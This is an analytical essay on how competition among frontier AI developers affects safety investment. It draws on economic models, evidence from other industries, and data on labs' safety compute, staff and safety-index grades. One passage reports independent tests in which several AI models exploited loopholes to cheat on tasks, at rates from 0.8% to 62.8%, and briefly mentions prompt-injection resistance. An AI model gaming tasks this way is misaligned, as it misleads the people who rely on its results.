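Rachel Kranton (2003) showed that competition for customers can eliminate high quality in this way. But Johannes Hörner (2002) found that competition can make reputation work, because disappointed customers can punish a firm only if they can switch to another. Together, these arguments suggest that a few profitable rivals may be better for reputation than either one firm or many struggling ones.

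Rare disasters are a harder case. If skipping a test creates a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, a careless developer will probably have the same clean record as a careful one for decades. One developer's disaster could also damage all the others, which Trout compares to the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. Each developer then has some reason to want its rivals to be careful, but it bears only part of the damage from its own carelessness, as with the shared danger in Gan's model.

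### Companies that build on a model

Many people use frontier models through products made by other companies. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to a language model to several firms, which use it to build competing products. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider first decides how much safety data to collect, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally how much to produce. Accidents cost the firms money but cost the provider nothing directly.

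A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, so the firm can sell more, partly by taking sales from rivals. The industry gains nothing when sales move from one firm to another, so competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profits. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to products that are fairly close substitutes (0.5 on his scale from 0 to 1), assuming that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents and that the provider's contribution is negligible. A firm's investment with two competitors in the market is set at 100.

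| Competing firms | Investment per firm | Best for the industry's profits | Best for customers and firms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 65 |

Competition can raise or lower safety investment, depending on the measure. It raises investment above the level that suits the industry, by 15% with two firms and by 100% with ten. But each firm invests less as rivals enter, because its sales and profits shrink. Ten firms together spend more than three times as much on safety as two do, yet each customer gets a less safe product.

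The last column leaves out harm to customers from accidents. Including it would usually raise the best level of investment, but not always, because safer products sell more, and the extra sales can bring more of the accidents that no amount of data can prevent.

The provider may invest too little because its safety data helps every firm, but it gets only part of that benefit back, through fees it has to bargain over. For example, suppose that it charges a subscription, has half the bargaining power, and its data carries over only partly to the firms' own tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in Tsoy's formula). If the firms also add their own data, the provider collects a quarter as much data as would be best for the whole group. Charging by usage instead makes it invest even less, because usage fees discourage the firms from using the model.

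When more firms build on a model, its provider invests more in safety because it can collect fees from more customers for the same data. If there are enough firms, the provider can do all the safety work.

This is competition among a developer's customers, not among the developers. Tsoy discusses rival providers only briefly, in an appendix. He expects them to lower fees without changing safety investment if switching is costly for firms. Otherwise, price competition would eliminate the providers' profits, and they would exit. Open-weight models also push fees down. But in his model, a firm that actually builds on one generally ends up with less safety than before, because it loses the benefit of the provider's extra work.

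Tsoy's analysis covers only errors that more training data can reduce, such as toxic language or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophic risks. Within those limits, it makes a reasonable case that commercial pressure leads firms to invest in some safety work.

He also finds that splitting the existing liability between the provider and the firms would change nothing, because the provider would recover its share through higher fees. Adding new liability raises investment if more data can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, the extra cost mainly lowers profits, and investment can fall.

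### Lighter pressure on newcomers

Public criticism and regulation may fall mainly on the largest companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how this affects competition between an established company and a newcomer. Each company trains a simple statistical model on a mixture of examples, some showing the most useful answer and others the safest. Including more safe examples makes the model less useful. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard to avoid damage to its reputation, and customers choose whichever model performs better.

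The newcomer can win with far less data. Suppose it has no safety standard to meet and the established company has unlimited data. The established company's performance still stops improving at a certain point, because its safe examples pull the model away from the most useful answers. The newcomer only has to reach that point. Jagadeesan and colleagues use an estimate from language models in which error is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power 0.34. With that estimate, cutting the share of safe examples the established company needs from 50% to 40% would nearly quadruple the data the newcomer needs to match it.

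When the established company's data is limited, the newcomer at first needs about as much data as the established company has, but this requirement then grows more slowly than the established company's data. Over a middle range, a tenfold increase in the established company's data raises the newcomer's requirement roughly 5.6 times. Beyond that range, the requirement hardly grows.

The advantage shrinks quickly if the newcomer has to meet a standard of its own. The advantage depends on the difference in performance that the two standards would cause if both companies had unlimited data. Each time that difference halves, the newcomer needs roughly eight to 15 times as much data, or even more when the standards are nearly equal.

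Jagadeesan and colleagues conclude that scrutinising dominant companies more closely encourages competition but harms safety, because smaller companies can get away with more violations. They call this a race to the bottom, but they treat the safety standards of both the established company and the newcomer as fixed. Average safety therefore falls only as customers move to the newcomer, and the paper doesn't show established companies lowering their own standards in response.

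Their customers also ignore safety when choosing a model, so safety is purely a competitive disadvantage. If some customers paid for safety, the established company could keep them, and the newcomer's advantage would be smaller. That advantage would also shrink if safe answers were more often the most useful ones, because the established company would then give up less performance.

### The race to the top

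Anthropic makes the best-known version of the argument that rivalry can improve safety. One of its stated company values is to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which developers have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. The idea is that when a frontier developer visibly adopts a good practice, customers, employees and policymakers ask other developers why they don't do the same, and the others follow.

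In a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, Amodei said that Anthropic loses its advantage when rivals copy a practice, but that the copying is good for the industry. Anthropic then has to come up with something new, he said. A company that only wanted profit would find being copied unattractive. In the coding example, suppose neither firm tests and each earns $50,000 a year. A firm that starts testing earns $55,000 a year until its rival follows, and $40,000 a year after that. At a discount rate of 10% a year, starting pays only if the rival takes more than about 11 years to respond.

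In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, quick responses help firms stay safe because neither firm can gain by speeding up. But when firms compete on safety, quick responses can help them avoid that competition altogether, because neither can gain for long by being safer. Much of the race to the top therefore depends on someone wanting more than profit, such as a founder or engineers who will only work for a careful company. A government could also sustain the race by turning the leader's practice into law, which would protect the leader from being undercut.

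The argument also depends on rivals copying each other's safety work. Outsiders can read a safety policy more easily than they can check the testing behind it, so rivals might match each other's policies while cutting the work itself.

The most serious objection is that a developer must be at the frontier to influence the others, and getting there adds a competitor to the race. In Gan's model, a fourth lab makes catastrophe more likely, so a careful newcomer would have to make the other three careful enough to outweigh that. Defenders of Anthropic's approach can reply that the other labs would have built the same systems anyway, and that at least one competitor now prioritizes safety. But that reply fails if the newcomer's models push the others to release theirs sooner. The reply's strength depends on how much rivals respond to the newcomer's speed compared with its safety practices, and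 a developer that leads on both exposes them to both influences.

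## What happened to safety when other industries became more competitive?

Economists have studied how garages, credit-rating agencies, carmakers, hospitals, banks and airlines respond to new rivals. As competition increased, firms took less care in some of these industries and more in others, and much depended on what customers wanted.

### Garages that sell a pass

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can still compete for customers by being more willing to pass their cars. Drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage can earn far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the test.

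In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. On average, 93% of cars passed, and a garage's pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles. Because only 7% of cars failed, one more rival led a garage to pass about one in 100 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times that effect, and the pass rate kept rising up to about the sixth rival.

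Bennett and colleagues checked whether garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars simply because cars in those areas were better. They looked at 442 facilities that test only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. These facilities did not pass more cars when there were more garages nearby. Competition also made almost no difference to the results for luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages.

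The strongest evidence of cheating comes from a rule that was stricter for newer cars. The test reads the car's onboard computer. A mechanic can erase the stored faults, but this also resets indicators that show whether the computer has had time to check the car again. The state accepted cars built before 2001 with up to two indicators unset, but newer cars with at most one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points, and the stricter rule almost eliminated this effect for newer cars.

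Bennett and colleagues also argue that new garages lead the decline in strictness as competition grows, because each additional rival raises their pass rates about four times as much as it raises those of established garages. But their estimates imply that with no rivals nearby, a new garage's pass rate is almost a percentage point lower than an established one's. New garages become more lenient than established ones only when they have five or more rivals nearby, and the average is 1.6.

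Competition probably explains only a small part of the cheating. Its effect is one in 100 per rival, whereas earlier studies of an older type of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that garages pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail.

Cheating does not always do lasting harm. Jason Snyder found in 2010 that liver-transplant centres facing more competition exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. Rival centres did the same, so the exaggerations largely cancelled out and patients' health hardly changed. Like exhaust fumes from different cars, the dangers from AI developers that all skip a test do not cancel out.

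### A third credit-rating agency

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors want accurate ratings, but borrowers pay for the ratings and want high ones. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

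Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared industries and years in which Fitch had a larger or smaller market share. Where its share was larger, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings. Those ratings were also less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded, and they predicted defaults less well. When Fitch's share was 13%, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, "investment-grade" borrowers, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was 31%.

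That comparison probably overstates the decline in accuracy. Becker and Milbourn's estimates imply that the default rate of investment-grade companies rose only from about 0.3% to 0.5%, while that of speculative companies fell from about 2.4% to 1.0%. Much of the change comes from risky companies defaulting less often, which could reflect a stronger economy. This analysis did not control for year or industry. When Becker and Milbourn added those controls, along with each company's finances, the link between ratings and defaults still weakened by almost two-thirds. A more demanding version roughly halved the estimated effect and left it only marginally significant. The data contain fewer than 200 defaults, too few to settle the size of the effect.

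Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the most likely explanation. As in Klein and Leffler's argument, an agency protects its reputation only if future profits make that worthwhile, and a third agency reduces those profits. Feedback is also slow, because agencies often rate a bond 10 or 20 years before it matures. Becker and Milbourn contrast this with stock analysts, whose forecasts investors can check within months. Other researchers found that competition improved analysts' work. Investors also pay indirectly for the analysts' advice they use, whereas borrowers pay the agencies that rate them.

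*Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the same question and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for hidden differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had also tried to rule out such differences, by predicting Fitch's growth from its 1995 market share, and this made their estimate larger. Because the two studies conflict, the inflation of corporate ratings has not been established.

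The results in other rating markets depend on which agency is the newcomer and how many agencies were already there. When S&P began to rate insurance companies, which previously had one main agency, ratings became more informative, according to a 2008 study that Becker and Milbourn cite. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a fourth agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been lenient to win business. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

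Garages and rating agencies are both inspectors, and the people they inspect choose and pay them, so the two studies are better evidence about companies that audit AI developers than about the developers themselves. If several auditors competed for the business of a few large developers, each would have a reason to be lenient.

### Quality that customers notice

Carmakers are more like AI developers, because they make the product and take the precautions themselves. In 2015, regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes a working paper by Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra that used roadside measurements of 288,350 vehicles in Europe from 2000 to 2012. They measured competition by each maker's market share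 and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose, and found that fiercer competition was associated with more misconduct.

Buyers can't check how much nitrogen oxide a car emits, but they notice its price and power, and reducing the emissions tends to make an engine less efficient. Carmakers did better at meeting emissions limits on expensive cars, whose profit margins covered the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers cared less about acceleration. They fell short where complying would have lost them sales or taken most of their margin.

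Tighter European limits had almost twice the effect of both measures of competition combined. A limit 1% stricter raised the probability of misconduct by 1.72%, because compliance became more expensive while inspectors remained easy to fool. This doesn't contradict the New York result, because the stricter rule there made cheating harder. Hu and Chopra's evidence is limited because a roadside sensor can detect excess emissions but not whether the maker intended them.

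Competition has more often improved quality that customers can see for themselves. Studies that Bennett and colleagues cite found that car dealers and supermarkets with more competitors kept more goods in stock. Ratings can make safety visible too. Trout describes how American car insurers jointly funded a research institute that publishes crash ratings. The insurers stood to gain because safer cars reduce their claims, and buyers had more reason to trust them than a carmaker grading its own cars.

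English hospitals offer the best comparison, because the government introduced competition twice under different rules. In the 1990s, hospitals negotiated prices with the public bodies that bought care for patients. Buyers could see prices and waiting times, but hospital death rates were not published for most of the decade. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals facing more competition had shorter waiting times but higher death rates among heart-attack patients. These hospitals appear to have shifted effort toward waiting times, which buyers could see, and away from quality of care, which was harder for them to judge.

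From 2006, patients in England could choose their hospital for planned treatment, and the government paid a fixed price for each type of case. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that heart-attack deaths then fell faster in areas with more competition. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) also found that competition saved lives, without raising costs. Critics objected that people having a heart attack go wherever the ambulance takes them, so hospitals could not have been competing for these patients. The researchers used heart-attack deaths as a sign of how well a hospital is run in general, which is plausible but leaves it uncertain how competition would have reduced deaths.

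When prices are fixed, firms compete on the kind of quality their customers want. Competition for English patients could save lives because they wanted good treatment, but New York drivers wanted their cars to pass inspection, so competing for their business could mean being lenient.

### Thin profits and safety

Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. Michael Keeley (1990) studied American banks, which regulation had once protected from competition. That protection made their charters, or licences to operate, valuable. A bank that failed lost its charter, so it had a reason to be careful. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, a sign that depositors thought them safer. He argued that as competition eroded the charters' value, banks had less to lose and took more risk. Insured depositors had little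 reason to object, since the government would repay them.

Boyd and De Nicolò (2005) pointed out that this argument concentrates on competition for deposits, but banks also compete to lend. In a concentrated market, banks charge high interest, and their borrowers take bigger risks to be able to pay it. More competition lowers interest rates, so borrowers take less risk and fewer loans fail. In their model, competition can therefore make banks safer, the opposite of Keeley's conclusion.

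Future profits have a less certain effect on an AI developer's caution than a charter has on a bank's. A bank already owns its charter and can lose it by being reckless, whereas much of a developer's value lies in dominance it hasn't yet won. Its profits from existing customers give it a reason to be careful, as a charter does, but the hope of dominance gives it a reason to hurry. In Gan's race model, the existing profits correspond to the ordinary business and the dominance to the prize.

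Nancy Rose (1990) followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, a period that includes the deregulation of fares and routes in 1978. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and incidents, especially the smaller ones. Yet the industry's accident rate kept falling after deregulation. The federal government still regulated safety, and aircraft and air-traffic control kept improving. So financial pressure can reduce safety at an individual airline, but other forces can outweigh its effect on the industry as a whole.

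Evans and Gilpatric, in a study Trout discusses, explain why financial pressure may affect firms differently. A company can fail because poor sales leave it without money or because an accident bankrupts it. If poor sales are the greater threat, spending on precautions brings failure closer, so the company cuts them. If an accident is the greater threat, the company may take even more care than would be best for society. Poor sales are more likely to be the main threat to a start-up whose next funding round depends on a successful launch, while an accident is more likely to be the main threat to a profitable developer with much to lose from a lawsuit. But even the profitable developer may give less weight to a very unlikely catastrophe than to next year's revenue.

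### Boeing and Airbus

The rivalry between Airbus and Boeing, the two major makers of large passenger jets, shows that competitive pressure can be strong even with few competitors. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with new, more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing responded in August 2011 with the 737 MAX, which also put new engines on an older design. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

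In a 2020 report, the Transportation Committee of the US House of Representatives blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes partly on pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo, which led Boeing to cut costs and keep to a tight schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the new model, so it had a strong reason to play down the new flight-control software, which it left out of the pilots' manual. The Federal Aviation Administration, which had to certify the aircraft, had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees.

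Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, a commentary from September 2026, treats the case as a precedent for how competition could affect self-regulation in AI. It explains the pressure on Boeing persuasively: a customer would pay less if safety required more training, a rival was already selling its product, and Boeing helped certify its own work. But one case can't show how often such pressure leads to disaster. Airbus and Boeing had competed for decades while flying became much safer, and a monopolist with the same influence over its regulator might also have cut corners. Boeing also had a commercial reason to prevent the crashes, which cost it billions of dollars, but that was not enough.

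### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI?

The table compares the industries in which researchers measured competition directly.

| Industry | What customers could reward | Prices | Who bore the harm | What went with more competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests in New York | A pass | Fixed | People who breathe the air | More false passes |
| Corporate bond ratings | A high rating | Charged to the borrower | Investors | Inflated ratings in one study, no change in another |
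| European cars | Price and power | Set by makers | People who breathe the air | More excess emissions |
| English hospitals in the 1990s | Low prices and short waits | Negotiated | Patients | More deaths, shorter waits |
| English hospitals from 2006 | Good treatment | Fixed | Patients | Fewer deaths |

Competition did harm mainly when customers could not see the relevant quality or preferred less of it. Who was harmed matters because it affects what customers prefer, but it doesn't determine the outcome. In both hospital reforms, any harm fell on patients, yet the results were opposite. Evidence on harm to people other than customers is thin outside the car industry. Trout cites one study that found more investment in pollution control in more concentrated industries, and a later study that contradicts it.

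Frontier AI shares some features with each group. Competition could improve the kinds of reliability that customers notice, such as whether a chatbot invents facts, much as it improved English hospital care after 2006. Testing whether a model would help with cyberattacks or conceal its aims is closer to controlling a car's nitrogen oxide emissions, because buyers can't check it and failures would mostly harm other people. And a cybersecurity company whose model keeps refusing to analyse malware has a reason to switch to a more permissive one, much like a driver looking for a more lenient tester after their car has failed.

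AI developers can compete by charging less, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.2. This makes them more like English hospitals in the 1990s, which could compete on price, than those after 2006, when prices were fixed. Capability scores are like hospital waiting times, because developers publish them for every release and customers can compare them. Safety results are harder to compare, since developers choose many of their own tests. Feedback on the worst AI risks is even slower than feedback on bonds, because most bonds eventually mature and investors then learn whether they are repaid.

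A regulator that sets a minimum standard can prevent competition from pushing safety below it, if cheating is difficult. Drug approval is one example. Pharmaceutical companies race to be first with a new treatment, and every month of testing uses up some of a drug's patent protection. Doctors and patients can't judge an untested drug for themselves. But since 1962, American law has required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug works, as well as that it is safe, before they can sell it. Companies can still compete to run trials more efficiently, but none can gain a lead by skipping them.

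Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half with little improvement in their quality, though other researchers attributed part of the decline to other causes. Delaying a drug also harms patients who would have benefited from it, and that harm is harder to see than the harm from a dangerous drug.

Drug trials also work because the regulator knows roughly what to measure. A trial can compare patients who take a drug with patients who don't, and most serious side effects appear in some of those who take it. Nobody has an equally reliable test for whether an AI system would behave dangerously in circumstances its testers haven't thought of. Frontier developers do much of the testing themselves and largely decide when a model is safe enough to release. In that respect they are closer to Boeing, whose employees certified parts of their own aircraft,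 than to a drug company waiting for approval.

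## How much do frontier developers spend on safety, and has the share changed as rivals multiplied?

Frontier developers do much of their own testing and decide how much to reveal about its cost. None is known to publish a yearly figure for safety spending. Outsiders have instead pieced together four kinds of evidence, none of which covers the whole period from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to the end of 2026.

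| Evidence | Period | What it suggests | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety | 2023–2024, OpenAI only | Far less than OpenAI promised | Fair on the promise, useless for a trend |
| Safety staff | Scattered reports, 2024–2026 | Heavy losses at OpenAI in 2024 | Poor |
| Published research | 2016–2025, three companies | Little about spending | Poor guide to effort |
| Expert grades | November 2024 to July 2026 | Three companies well ahead, no steady trend | Fair for comparing companies, poor for trends |

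### A fifth of OpenAI's chips

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. By May 2024 the team no longer existed. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, reported that its computing power had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips.

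The shortfall is hard to measure because OpenAI never gave details of the promise. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, notes that OpenAI did not define how it would measure the 20%, what period it covered or how anyone could check it. According to Quartz, one person familiar with the team said OpenAI hadn't made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year.

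The promise also covered a fixed stock of chips, while OpenAI's total was growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that total at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at the end of 2025. ClawdBytes' *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute yet* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's analysis, reports that the total grew roughly fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, which implies about 106,000 at the end of 2023. The table shows what share of OpenAI's computing power a promise based on that stock would have guaranteed in later years.

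| End of year | OpenAI's total (H100 equivalents) | Guaranteed share if the promise meant 20% each year | Guaranteed share if it meant 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 106,000 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 425,000 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Even the more generous promise, kept in full, would have guaranteed safety research only about 1% of OpenAI's computing power within two years. (The figures are rough. OpenAI made the promise in July, not December, and "secured" may have included chips that it had ordered but not received.)

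A New Yorker investigation found that the team got 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. If that was a share of the total at the time, it fell short of both versions of the promise, which would have come to roughly 12% and 3% by May 2024.

It is unclear whether rivals caused the shortfall. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long run in first place in March 2024, so the safety team lost its fight for chips just as OpenAI was losing its lead, as race models would predict. But ChatGPT's customers also needed chips, and a monopolist with the same customers would have had to choose between them and safety research. OpenAI had internal troubles too. Its board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, who sat on that board and co-led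 the safety team, seemed to disappear afterwards (Goldman 2024).

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed much more about its computing costs in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its planned stock-market listing. Its total computing costs rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the later figure went on training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. That sum includes safety research but does not separate it from research that makes models more capable. To keep the same share, safety research's computing budget must also have grown about fivefold; if it only doubled, its share fell by about 60%.

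Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over the same year, so the main constraint was probably chips rather than money. Anthropic reports that its customers have consistently wanted more computing power than it has. A chip running a safety experiment cannot also serve customers or train the next model, so rising revenue makes it easier to hire safety researchers than to give them chips.

What companies disclose also depends on the audience. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic wants to look like a normal company to investors and so plays down what it would give up for safety. A developer recruiting safety researchers has an incentive to emphasize those sacrifices.

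### Staff and papers

Outsiders can count people more easily than chips, but only if they know who works on safety. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI, including its co-founder John Schulman. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, had resigned in May, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit in April, estimated that nearly half of about 30 people working on long-term safety had left. OpenAI moved the Superalignment team's work into its wider research, so outsiders no longer had a separate team to count.

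Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, so the industry's total safety effort may have changed much less than OpenAI's did. Their moves also support one part of the race-to-the-top argument, that a reputation for care helps a developer recruit.

More recent counts are rough. Olson suggested in March 2026 that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred (*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*). According to Mowshowitz (*AI #190*), OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026 without a good explanation. Outsiders can't tell how large a loss that is without knowing how many remain.

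A safety team can grow and still become a smaller share of a company's staff. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Dividing the annual revenue in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) by these figures implies that its staff grew from about 2,000 to about 5,300, so its safety team would have had to more than double to keep the same share.

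Published research gives a longer record. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a LessWrong post, covers 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 from Anthropic since 2021 and 233 Google DeepMind papers since 2023. A language model classified each title as safety-related or not, and a statistical model then estimated how the safety share of each company's research changed over time.

The OpenAI sample has about six posts a year. If two of the six were about safety, a 90% confidence interval for the underlying share would run from about 12% to 65%, so the sample could miss almost any change from year to year. Google DeepMind's list is hard to compare with the other two because a company will add a paper to an index more readily than it will publish a front-page post about one.

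Competition can also distort the measure. Suppose a developer writes 10 safety papers and 30 capability papers a year and publishes them all, so safety makes up 25% of its published work. If rivals catch up and the developer starts keeping 20 of the capability papers secret, safety's share rises to 50%, although the developer does no more safety research than before.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares more developers than any of these counts. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, has published four editions since November 2024. For the July 2026 edition, it collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts then graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute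 averaged their grades.

The table shows three of the editions. The 2024 grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The last column is the average grade in July 2026 on the American scale, where a C is 2.0 and a B is 3.0.

| Developer | November 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
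| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | not graded | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The grades have not fallen steadily as competition has grown. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's grades improved between 2024 and 2025, while rivals were catching up. After December 2025, four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose.

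Much of the movement in scores may be noise. In July 2026, OpenAI scored 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If one of the seven experts had graded it a single step higher throughout, its score would have risen by about 0.04. The panel and the list of companies have also changed between editions. Because the experts grade against absolute standards, a company could lose marks without changing its practices as its models become more dangerous.

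A company's Index score also depends on how much it discloses. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. These are also the four lowest-ranked companies. They may do less safety work, or they may do some that the experts couldn't see. Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach of releasing open-weight models.

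The institute also has a stake in the question and wants the Index to create reputational pressure for higher standards. Its president, Max Tegmark, has said in a Los Angeles Times article carried by Magzter that the lack of regulation puts AI companies in a race to the bottom. Alongside the grades, the institute lists changes that could raise each company's score with "relatively modest effort". Many of these concern published policies, so a company can improve its grade without spending much more on research.

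eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) also points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model performs. The start-up Gray Swan has begun to test that directly, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes the results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes to cheat on 0.8% of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 on 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 62.8%. But when attackers hid malicious instructions in the text a model was reading, two other Google models resisted best. The cheating results broadly match the Index, except for Google's. They measure outcomes, though, and a developer could get a better outcome from a more capable model without spending more on safety.

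### Leaders, followers and newcomers

Developers with similar capabilities can earn very different safety grades, so position in the race does not determine how careful they are. Google, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI scored between 153.9 and 156.4 on Epoch AI's capability index in August 2026, a difference of about two months of progress. Their safety grades ranged from C to F. Alibaba had the most capable model of the five but scored less than half as much as Google on safety.

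Anthropic and OpenAI led on both capability and safety, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' models. But the two were less than one point apart, and race models predict that such close rivals will be careless if the race is decisive.

The theories of product quality and reputation also predict that leaders take more care, because they have profitable customers to lose. Newcomers have less to protect and, in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, face lighter scrutiny. The three companies with an F, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all started in 2023 and are the youngest of the nine. Anthropic, the next youngest, started in 2021 and has the highest grade, so age explains only part of the pattern. The founders' aims and public pressure at home probably matter too.

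More computing power doesn't bring a better grade either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most computing power in 2025, in similar amounts, and that Anthropic had much less than OpenAI.

The grades by area are more informative than the overall ranking. The product-quality models predict that developers will work hardest on problems their customers notice. The nine companies averaged about 1.3 on current harms, the damage existing models already do, and 0.4 on existential safety, which concerns keeping control of far more powerful systems. No company scored higher on existential safety than on current harms. The pattern was similar in the previous edition, when every company got a D or an F on existential safety, according to Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025).

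One would expect that gap if customers reward only the safety they can see. It could also mean that existential safety is harder. The experts doubted that methods for detecting a misbehaving model would prevent the harm, and a company can't close the gap just by spending more if nobody has found a method that works.

### Twice the money, a fifth of the share

Suppose a developer had two close rivals in 2023 and seven in 2026. Over that period, its yearly budget rose from $100 million to $1 billion, and its safety spending rose from $10 million to $20 million. The company could truthfully announce that its safety spending had doubled, even though safety's share of the budget would have fallen from 10% to 2%.

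Neither has shown how the extra rivals affected the developer's spending, because nobody observed what it would have spent in 2026 with only two rivals. The table gives two explanations that fit the same accounts.

| Cause | Effect on safety spending if rivalry lowers it | Effect if rivalry raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher revenue | +$20 million | +$2 million |
| More dangerous models | +$15 million | +$1 million |
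| New legal duties | +$5 million | +$2 million |
| More rivals | −$30 million | +$5 million |
| Total change | +$10 million | +$10 million |

Without the new rivals, the developer would have spent $50 million under the first explanation and $15 million under the second. Researchers call this an identification problem. Several causes changed together, so the data cannot show how much each one contributed.

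All four causes have grown at the frontier. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers adding safeguards to models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks that year, which tie capability thresholds to required safeguards, and a few jurisdictions began to turn such practices into law. Safety work could therefore have risen over this period because of dangerous capabilities or new laws, even if rivalry was reducing it.

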